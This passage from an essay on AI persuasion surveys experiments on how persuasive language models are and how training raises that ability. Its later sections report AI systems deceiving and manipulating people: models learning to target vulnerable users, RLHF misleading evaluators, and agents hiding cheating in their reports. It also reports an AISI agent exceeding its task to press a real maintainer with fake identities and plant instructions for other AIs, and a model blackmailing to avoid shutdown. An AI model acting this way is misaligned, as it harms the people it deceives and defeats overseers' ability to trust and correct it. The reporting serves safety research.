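The false claims don't seem to be what made the models persuasive. Telling the larger Llama model to make things up didn't make its conversations more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the number of false claims didn't predict persuasiveness in any of the experiments after controlling for the total number of claims. A model that tries to supply more facts than it reliably knows may simply start producing dubious ones.

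Hackenburg and colleagues also examined the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instructions and training they expected to be most persuasive. These conversations moved people by 15.9pp, compared with 9.4pp for the average condition. They contained about 22 checkable claims each, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate.

### Learning from simulated listeners

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, retrained the persuader itself, whereas the reward model only helped a persuader choose between replies. They gave Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters, a persuasion task based on the theory behind the prosecutor and the judge. The listener was another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which read an argument about a controversial claim and picked one of seven positions, from strong opposition to strong support.

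The researchers used reinforcement learning on about 2,700 cases and rewarded the persuader according to how much closer the listener was to the desired position at the end than at the start. This objective directly rewards changing a listener's mind, so the skill it produces isn't a side effect.

The table shows how far the listener moved on average over three rounds of argument, in points on the seven-point scale. The middle column gives the better result from two training algorithms. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, had no extra training in persuasion.

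| Listener | 3B model before training | 3B model after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

The small model trained with only the first listener but improved with all three, so it can't have learned only that listener's quirks. With the first listener, it came close to the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 0.44 without this training. It remained far behind DeepSeek-R1, whose lead came from general training.

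Size alone made little difference within the Llama 3 family. With the same listener, the eight-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.42, just below the 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o scored 0.62 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.04. DeepSeek-R1 did best by a wide margin, and had also done far better than GPT-4o in the easier version of MindGames. Its advantage may come from training in reasoning, but these models differ in too many other ways for us to be sure.

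The choice of listener mattered even more than the training. Before any training, the small model shifted Mistral-7B's views further than DeepSeek-R1 shifted Llama-3.1-8B's. Cheng and You asked 45 people to read 149 conversations, and on the whole their ratings suggested that the listener's changes of mind were reasonable in direction and size. But all these conversations were between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, and the readers were rating how a model responded to persuasion, which doesn't show whether they would have been persuaded themselves. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to persuade other language models, but it's unclear whether the skill carries over to people. Nobody tested the retrained model on people, and the three listeners may share weaknesses that people don't have, like the simulated listeners that Moore and colleagues could sway by repetition alone.

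### One stage of training at a time

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, studied persuasion with human readers. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write more persuasively, so they first trained it on conspiracy web pages to make it comply. They then fine-tuned it on arguments for various claims.

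In the last stage, they gave the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour whichever had changed readers' opinions more. This is *preference optimisation*, which teaches a model from comparisons instead of from examples to copy.

In total, 835 American adults each read a text on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico, and rated their position before and after. One group read neutral texts. The others read texts from one of the three stages or from GPT-4, all adapted to the reader's age, politics, values and other details. The average changes, on the study's own scale, were:

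| Source of the text | Average change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| After conspiracy training | 0.103 |
| After fine-tuning on arguments | 0.178 |
| After preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on arguments raised the persuasive effect by 73%, or about 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation added almost nothing. It drew on the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from them.

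In the British experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning on persuasive conversations barely helped, perhaps because the models had a different starting point. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already hold an ordinary conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had just learned to write like a conspiracy website, and they didn't test it before it was trained on conspiracy pages. Fine-tuning on arguments may have taught the model to persuade, or restored an ability that the conspiracy pages had damaged. If coherence and staying on topic explain much of a model's effect, restoring them could easily produce a gain of this size.

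The result for GPT-4 is also questionable. It was told to be persuasive and given a profile of each reader, yet its texts did no better than neutral ones. GPT-4 models wrote messages that clearly changed opinions in both Hackenburg and Margetts's study and the American single-message experiment. In an additional analysis, Dalmiere and colleagues even found GPT-4 ahead of neutral text by 0.127 for readers with middling initial views, which doesn't fit well with the nearly identical averages. They also didn't register their plan in advance. So the study gives some evidence that training on arguments can make a small model more persuasive to people, but only weak evidence that such a model is more persuasive than a much larger one.

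### Persuasion training measured in compute

The slope from the British experiments lets us convert each gain into compute. If a tenfold increase adds $b$, a gain of $G$ is worth $G/b$ tenfold increases. For the reward model's effect on the open models,

$$\frac{2.32}{1.59} \approx 1.46,$$

which means about $10^{1.46} \approx 29$ times as much compute. The same calculation for the other changes gives:

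| Change | Gain (pp) | Tenfold increases | Times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 1.46 | 29 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Instructions to use facts | 2.29 | 1.44 | 28 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 0.27 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 2.20 | 159 |

Even within the range of models tested, these figures are rough. Given the uncertainty in the slope alone, the first could be anywhere from 12 to 147 times. The slope for identically tuned models, 1.83pp, is probably better for this row, since the reward model worked on open models with that kind of tuning. It gives 1.27 tenfold increases, or 19 times the compute. The larger Llama took about 51 times as much compute to train as the smaller one, which at 1.83pp per tenfold increase is worth 3.1pp, about as much as the reward model added to the smaller one.

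Extrapolating to future models is much less reliable. The clear slope comes from open models, most of them far smaller than the leading commercial ones. At the commercial models' slope of 0.32pp per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 2.32pp would take more than seven such increases. That slope may well be zero, in which case no amount of compute would be enough. The compute figures for commercial models are also outside estimates.

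In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the best-fitting curve was flatter than a straight line on this kind of scale. According to that curve, a message from a model with 30 trillion parameters would be only 1.25pp more persuasive than one from a model with 300 billion. Another curve fitted somewhat worse but allowed a gain of perhaps 5pp. Data from existing models can't rule out either curve with much confidence.

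The larger problem is that compute no longer tracks general ability very well. Developers now get much of their progress from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, which this measure of compute leaves out. Even if persuasiveness did not rise with compute, more capable models could still be more persuasive. The newest models in the British experiments date from spring 2025.

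### How much of the skill arrives unasked

Researchers told the models to persuade in all these experiments, so the results measure capability rather than propensity. They do show how persuasive a model can be before anyone trains it to persuade. The smaller Llama moved people by about 6pp after tuning on ordinary conversations and by about 9pp with the reward model, so roughly two thirds of its final effect was present without the reward model. Commercial models moved people by about 9 to 12pp as released, and the reward model added less than 1pp.

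A model trained only to predict the next word can't reliably follow an instruction to persuade, so researchers have to tune it a little before they can test it. Most of its ability to write a persuasive paragraph probably comes from the text it first learned from rather than from the tuning. In a pilot for the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on 10,000 ordinary examples and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between it and Meta's own version, which had been tuned far more extensively.

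Instructions and the reward model also drew on abilities the models already had. The instruction to use facts did not change the model's weights. The reward model only picked from replies that the persuading model had written itself, so even Llama-3.1-8B could already write replies about as persuasive as GPT-4o's. Without the reward model, it didn't use them often enough. The reward model added a way to predict which replies would change a person's mind, and the researchers needed tens of thousands of conversations with real people to train it.

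This roughly fits the practice objection. General training teaches a model to write persuasively, while practice on people improves its predictions of how they will react. But the commercial models gained little from a reward model that had this practice. Perhaps their developers' post-training, some of which rewards answers that people like, had already taught them to give the more persuasive replies. The jump between the two versions of GPT-4o would fit this explanation. If this explanation is right, developers can make a model considerably more persuasive while training it for something else. Only OpenAI can check whether that happened with GPT-4o.

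## How persuasive are language models compared with people?

Whether a model that moves opinions by 10 percentage points is unusually persuasive depends on how far a person would move them in the same conversation. Until 2025, models seemed to do about as well as people. Linch cites a 2025 meta-analysis in which Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies and found no significant difference, though the results of individual studies varied widely. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, attributes most of the variation to the choice of model, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message.

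In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 was more persuasive than people only when it received personal data about its opponent. This result fits poorly with the larger British experiments, where personal data added less than 1 percentage point.

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in three countries. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris two months before the US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, reports that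 supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success among the 27 rhetorical strategies the team analysed.

But an ad can't answer a question or respond to an objection, so outdoing one is easier than outdoing a person who can.

### Models against expert persuaders

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with skilled persuaders who had good reasons to try hard. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

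Three of the experiments were about political opinions. As in the earlier British experiments, participants rated a policy proposal before and after a typed conversation, this time lasting about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuading models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told the models to rely on information, which had worked best before. They didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

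The human persuaders came from four groups. The first was a sample of ordinary crowd workers. For the second, the researchers held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 crowd workers and invited roughly the top tenth. The third was made up of competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues everyone would argue about and spent about eight paid hours each researching them. The fourth group worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

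The best persuaders in each group won prizes of up to £1,000, except among the ordinary crowd workers, who could win £10. The debaters and tournament winners also earned about £8 per conversation on average, with the amount depending on how well they did relative to the AI.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Effect on opinions (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
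| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models moved people by about 13 percentage points. Their lead over the debaters was 4.6 points when AI results were pooled across the three experiments, and 6.0 points when the debaters were compared only with the models in their own experiment. The models were ahead on all ten issues, and by more among participants who knew little about the issue.

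Averages could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately. The highest estimate for a person was 9.9 percentage points, while the models averaged 13.9 in the same analysis. Most people held too few conversations for a precise estimate, so the method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, and it would also pull down a real outlier. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were above the models at the usual threshold for significance. Chance alone would produce about 16 if all 318 people were exactly as persuasive as the models.

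The narrow spread in persuasiveness among people doesn't show how persuasive it is possible to be. Within a group, persuaders' true effects differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7pp, and world-class debaters beat the best crowd workers by about 1pp. Someone who had tested only people might have concluded that nobody can do much better than 10pp in a short typed chat, but the models did better.

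### Coaching the debaters and slowing the models

The debaters wrote 54 words per message on average and took about 95 seconds per message, while the models wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close the gap by making changes for both the debaters and the models.

First they coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose by 1.0pp, which could easily be chance, and they still trailed the models by 4.1pp.

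Then the researchers restricted the models to messages of about 51 words, sent after about 92 seconds. Delaying a message is easy, but models don't reliably obey a word limit. So each day the researchers reset the length that they asked for, using

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t},$$

where $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average message length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the conversations and the target is 51, the formula asks for 45 words in the rest. This matches the average length, though not the length of any particular message.

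The restricted models lost their lead and tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0pp (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Linch describes the design as adding boosts to the human side and handicaps to the AI side until the two matched. That describes the contest fairly, but the handicap also helps explain the result. Models have an advantage when they can write long messages quickly, and this experiment found no advantage when they can't.

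The tie is still impressive for the models because the debaters were among the best in the world at a closely related skill, had picked the issues, and had already done about 16 hours of paid preparation.

### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models are more persuasive because they fit more information into a conversation. They again counted checkable claims automatically, and found about 37 per conversation for the unrestricted models and about 12 for the restricted ones. Across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, a linear fit on the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness ($R^2 = 0.89$). The fit was about as close among the human conditions alone and among the AI conditions alone.

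Claims predicted persuasiveness better than words did. Sounding more certain also didn't explain the models' advantage. They used fewer words such as "absolutely" than people did, though they also hedged less.

These results don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and 13 averages can fit closely even when the relationship in individual conversations is weak. The restriction also reduced length, speed and the number of claims at once, and people who wait a minute and a half for every reply may lose interest.

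The debaters' own figures fit the claim account imperfectly. Coaching led them to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3.0 to 4.6. The restricted models made about 12 claims in messages of similar length, yet they persuaded people no better. Suppose the drop from 37 claims to 12 caused the models' entire loss of 4.2pp. On a logarithmic scale, each halving of the number of claims would then cost

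$$\frac{4.2}{\log_2(37/12)} \approx 2.6$$

percentage points, and the coached debaters should have finished about 3.6pp behind the restricted models. Perhaps the restriction hurt the models in ways other than removing claims, or perhaps the debaters got more out of each claim. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims across all conditions, people came out 1.4pp ahead of the models, though the interval ran from −0.1 to 3.0.

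The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Counting only accurate claims lowered the $R^2$ to 0.75, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so the truthfulness of a persuasive model depends mostly on who builds and instructs it.

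### Donations

People can change an answer on a scale without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised over £820,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

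Participants gave 21.3p more than the control group after talking to the model and 6.6p more after talking to a canvasser. The model persuaded more people to give something, and those who did gave 12.9p more on average.

The experiment shows that the advantage extends beyond people's stated opinions to their actions. Linch objects that Hackenburg and colleagues overstate the result, because donations of less than a pound may be poor evidence about real decisions to donate. People may give away a survey bonus more readily than their own savings. The canvassers also had to type, although they talk for a living. So the result is better evidence that a model can use text to persuade a willing stranger to give a small amount than that it can replace a fundraising team.

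### Social skill, or knowledge and speed?

Social skill depends on predicting people's reactions, and the experiments with debaters and canvassers did not measure whether the models could do that. Participants did report what they thought of their partners, and those in the donation experiment rated the model as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

Participants also rated the model higher on all 14 questions about how their partner had encouraged them to give, from stirring emotions to helping them plan a donation. Such uniform ratings may not reflect social skill alone. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who feel convinced may give their partner high marks for everything, so a high rating for empathy may be partly a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

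When the models were slowed down and had to write like people, participants' ratings of the strength of the models' arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation each fell by six or seven points. Participants rated the models 7.5 points more human but were persuaded less. This is some evidence that the models had not been winning mainly through rapport, since we would then expect the ratings of feeling understood and enjoyment to fall most.

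Human persuaders were also no more persuasive when they relied on social methods than when they relied on facts. In 71% of their conversations, they reported depending more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. Rapport may matter little in a typed chat with a stranger, or these persuaders may not have been very good at building it. The canvassers, who had the most practice at talking to strangers, did slightly worse than the tournament winners.

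Quantity can also stand in for social skill. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that matters to a particular listener. A persuader who makes $n$ claims finds it with probability

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is about 46% for 12 claims and 85% for 37. A persuader who could read the listener well would choose the right claim at once. A model that knows a great deal and writes quickly can get a similar result without knowing which claim it was. This is one of three explanations that Hackenburg and colleagues consider. Each claim might also add a little, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't separate these.

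So the models' advantage seems to come more from knowledge and speed than from social skill, and they get knowledge and speed from general training and ordinary computing hardware. This supports the argument that persuasiveness comes with general ability. The practice objection remains, because a model could be poor at steering people's reactions and still out-argue a champion debater in text.

The advantage matters even though it depends on speed, because a reviewer who argues with a coding agent faces a model whose speed is not restricted.

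The models' advantage might shrink in speech, because people talk several times faster than the debaters typed, which works out at about 34 words per minute, while a model can't usefully speak faster than its listener can follow. It is less clear that a human voice and face would help much beyond this. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. They didn't test speech themselves.

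### What remains after a few months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policies rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these participants, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9pp to 1.9pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3pp to 0.4pp, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The models were still ahead by 1.5pp, with an interval from 0.5 to 2.4.

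Donors also received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the model nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave this time.

The small effect that remained rules out the explanation that participants only told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since the difference should then have disappeared long after the conversation. The models' effect also didn't fade faster than the human one, as it might have if long, rapid messages had overwhelmed people without convincing them. However, the researchers hadn't registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, and many participants didn't return.

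However, Linch mentions a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with a GPT-4 model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later. The two results don't contradict each other, because the topics differ and the follow-up came much sooner in this experiment.

A remaining effect of 1.9 percentage points is small for a single 14-minute conversation, but repeated conversations could have a larger effect. If each one added a lasting 1.9 points, five would add 9.5. But people may stop responding to arguments they have heard before, or the remaining 1.9 points may also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research. The question matters most for AI assistants, which many people already consult repeatedly.

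### Few signs outside the laboratory

Linch guessed in October 2026 that AI persuasion was somewhere between the level of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional, such as a salesperson. He accepts the experimental results but gives more weight to his overall impression that AI persuasion has had little effect in the world. If models beat champion debaters, we might expect to notice them changing minds in public. His estimate, about which he is moderately uncertain, is also lower than the experiments suggest because he defines persuasion broadly, including diplomacy and the founding of new ideologies, which a 14-minute chat doesn't test.

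Tadepalli, writing the following month, makes the case from specific failures. His main example is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. About 90% of that money supported Republicans, who did badly. If the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

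This is weak evidence about how persuasive language models are, because the ads mostly tested generated video. NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes one in which Democratic politicians in Greek armour hide inside a Trojan horse labelled "DEFINITELY NOT COMMUNISM". A Democratic strategist suggested that such ads failed because they were absurd. Such an ad holds no conversation and offers few facts, so nothing in the experiments implied that it would work. Election results and polling errors also have too many other causes to reveal the effect of a set of ads.

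The text-message campaigns are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts during the 2026 campaign, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and AI agents, or a little over one for every hundred texts. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

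He takes these figures as a sign of weakness. They do show that AI agents reached few people, but an hour is a long time to text with a political campaign, and the figures don't measure how many of those voters changed their minds.

He also points to covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In OpenAI's first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations also failed before they had an audience to persuade. The report also covers early models and only the operations that OpenAI caught, and an operation that persuaded people without attracting attention would be harder to find.

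### The Reddit experiment

In at least one case, a model seems to have changed the minds of people who hadn't signed up for an experiment. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write for accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Linch, the accounts did better at changing minds than about 98% of real users. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments against those from the forum, the model had placed at about the 78th percentile.

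Linch takes the difference as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. But the two percentiles measure different things, because how highly judges rate an argument doesn't always match how much it changes people's minds.

The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An invented life story may persuade where a plain argument would not, so the result reflects both skill at arguing and willingness to deceive. Linch thinks the lying makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI to do serious harm won't follow research ethics either.

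Unlike the audiences of election campaigns and influence operations, the forum's users want replies, read them, and expect to say so if a reply changes their mind. People who post there may also be unusually open to reasoned debate. The experiment therefore contradicts the claim that AI persuasion fails outside the laboratory, but only where people are willing to listen. Tadepalli allows for this in the subtitle "AIs can out-debate you, but they can't make you listen".

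### Explaining the gap

Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional means. Since generating a conversation costs very little, most of the $48 to $75 must go on finding people willing to have one.

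A rough calculation suggests that reach could account for most of the gap. Suppose a campaign contacts many voters by text, 1.7% of them reply, and the AI moves each of those by the full 12.9 points measured in the experiments. The average effect on everyone contacted is

$$0.017 \times 12.9 \approx 0.22$$

points. Ten months later, if the effect fades as it did in the follow-up, it is about 0.03 points. A persuader could therefore be better than any human debater and still make no visible difference to an election.

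Studies would also be unlikely to detect an average effect as small as 0.22 points. If opinions vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting that difference with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 200,000 people in each of two groups. Poor measurement can therefore explain why we don't see a small average effect, but it is a weaker explanation for why we don't see a large one, which should have shown up somewhere by now.

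Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for experiments may not hold their beliefs very strongly. The *Nature* results partly fit this idea. Chatbots moved voters much less in the American presidential race, where many people had firm views of both candidates, than in Canada or Poland. But they still moved American voters by 3.9 points, more than the ads did, so firm views seem to reduce the effect without removing it.

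Distrust of AI might be another obstacle, since nobody told participants in the expert comparison that they could be talking to a machine. There is little evidence for this so far, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

The models may also be less skilled at other kinds of persuasion. The human experts were strangers to the participants, whereas a friend or a family doctor can draw on years of trust. Nobody in these experiments had to negotiate a contract, keep a supporter loyal for a year, or persuade someone to do something risky. Experienced salespeople and politicians might have done better than the debaters. Linch's lower estimate is reasonable if these skills count, though the evidence for it is mainly a lack of visible results, which we would also see if the models reached few people.

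If models lack skill outside short chats, an attentive audience won't help them much, but if they lack reach, they should do well wherever people already have a reason to read what they write. A campaign has to interrupt voters, but a maintainer reads an agent's messages because reviewing its work is her job, and an employee reads an assistant's answer because she asked for it. Poor results with text messages to voters are therefore weak evidence that models would fail to persuade the maintainer or the employee.

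## Do systems with narrow goals turn to persuasion unasked?

A model that beats champion debaters when told to persuade may never try to persuade a maintainer unprompted. To find out whether a system will do this, we need cases where it had some other objective, a person could help or hinder it, and nobody told it to influence that person. Few cases fit completely. In some, the system's score already depended on somebody's agreement, while in others the task was purely technical and the system brought people into it.

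In an early case, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained programs to negotiate with a partner over items such as books, hats and balls, which the two sides valued differently (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Each program was scored on the value of the items it got, and it practised against another program that imitated human negotiators. Some programs learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later pretend to sacrifice it. Nobody had designed them to do this, but every deal needed the partner's agreement, so the objective gave them a reason to influence the partner.

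In 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested GPT-4 before its release, had the model try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The model asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a visual impairment. The testers hadn't told the model to lie, but they had steered it to TaskRabbit and carried out its steps in the browser, so it didn't come up with hiring a person by itself.

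### When people's approval is the score

Chatbot developers often train models on users' ratings, so the models are scored directly on how people react. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models this way with simulated users in settings that resembled everyday chatbot use. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while treating everyone else appropriately.

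A small calculation shows why training would produce such selective behaviour. Suppose that 70% of users approve of an honest reply, and that a manipulative reply wins over 95% of vulnerable users but only 30% of the rest. If 2% of users are vulnerable, manipulating everybody lowers approval to about 31%. Manipulating only the vulnerable users gives

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.70 = 0.705.$$

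Average approval rises by only half a percentage point, which a developer might not notice. But it rises by 25 points in conversations with vulnerable users, which is where training strengthens the manipulation. Spot checks could also miss the manipulation, because someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

Williams and Carroll showed that training can find manipulable users if there are any, but their results don't establish how many real people would reward a chatbot for manipulating them.

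Wen, Zhong and colleagues used real people as evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training models to give answers that people prefer. After the models were trained this way, evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer accepted more of the models' answers as correct, although the models weren't right more often. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems.

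Nobody needs to want this for it to happen. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $t$ the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. The approval rate is then

$$A = c\,t + (1-c)\,f.$$

A model trained on human approval can raise its approval rate by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If 90% of its answers are correct, getting people to approve another 10% of its wrong answers adds only one percentage point to its approval rate. If 30% are correct, the same change adds seven points. So training on approval rewards misleading people most on tasks the model usually gets wrong.

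El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to compete for customers, voters and social media users, again with simulated audiences. The models became more successful, but their messages also changed in ways nobody had asked for:

| Setting | Gain | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
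| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models were asked to sell, which is a form of persuasion, so only the deception was unasked. It appeared even when they were explicitly told to stay truthful. The 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media is relative, so it could mean a rise from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 20% to 58%. The figures also don't show that the deception caused the gains, and in the British experiments on political persuasion, false claims didn't seem to be what changed people's minds.

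### When the score is a technical task

The clearest case involving a technical task comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test of how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the full extent of the models' abilities.

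In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Some of these actions targeted other AI systems. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and agents in later runs found and used accounts it had left behind. There were also attempts to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them.

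Other actions were aimed at people. One Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also contacted other people directly to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Scientific American reports that AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

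The maintainer had no part in the challenge AISI set. Their approval mattered to the agent only because the agent had decided to solve the challenge through the project. Someone's approval can come to matter in this way with almost any technical objective if the agent can use the internet, since somebody controls nearly everything it might find useful there.

Part of the explanation may be that the agent saw no better option. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. In the earlier reviewer example, a persuasive message was worth sending only if the risk of it backfiring was below about 19%. If improving the code had offered a 2% chance of success instead of 65%, the message would have been worth sending even with a 97% risk. But AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve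 the challenge as intended.

AISI never told the agent to deceive anyone, but it also hadn't specifically told the agent not to, since it had been unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction.

The AI agent MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 also involved a technical assignment and a maintainer who stood in the way. The motive and the operator's part in the attack remain uncertain, so *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) goes further than the evidence when it describes the attack as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision. The agent's personality file also encouraged it to push back, whereas nothing similar is known to have steered Mythos 5 towards the maintainer.

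A milder form of the behaviour may be much more common. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that agents working for a long time on very difficult tasks quite often cheat without making this clear in their reports, even when the user would obviously want to know. Their misleading write-ups can also convince other AI systems that continue the project.

Such a report is persuasion in the sense used here, because it leads the user to believe that the work is sound. The user affects the score whenever they decide whether the task is finished. These are one person's impressions, without counts, and some of the reports may be mistaken rather than manipulative. But they fit the approval formula, because the problem is worst on tasks that are hard for agents to do and hard for users to check.

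### Scenarios designed to produce manipulation

Researchers have also built fictional situations to see whether models will manipulate people. In the best known, from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, models could read a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

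In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained how the researchers got this result. If a model tried to email the chief executive instead, they added a line to its prompt saying that the chief executive was on a plane and out of reach. They kept removing options in this way. Lynch defended the approach as a deliberately shocking demonstration of what the risks look like.

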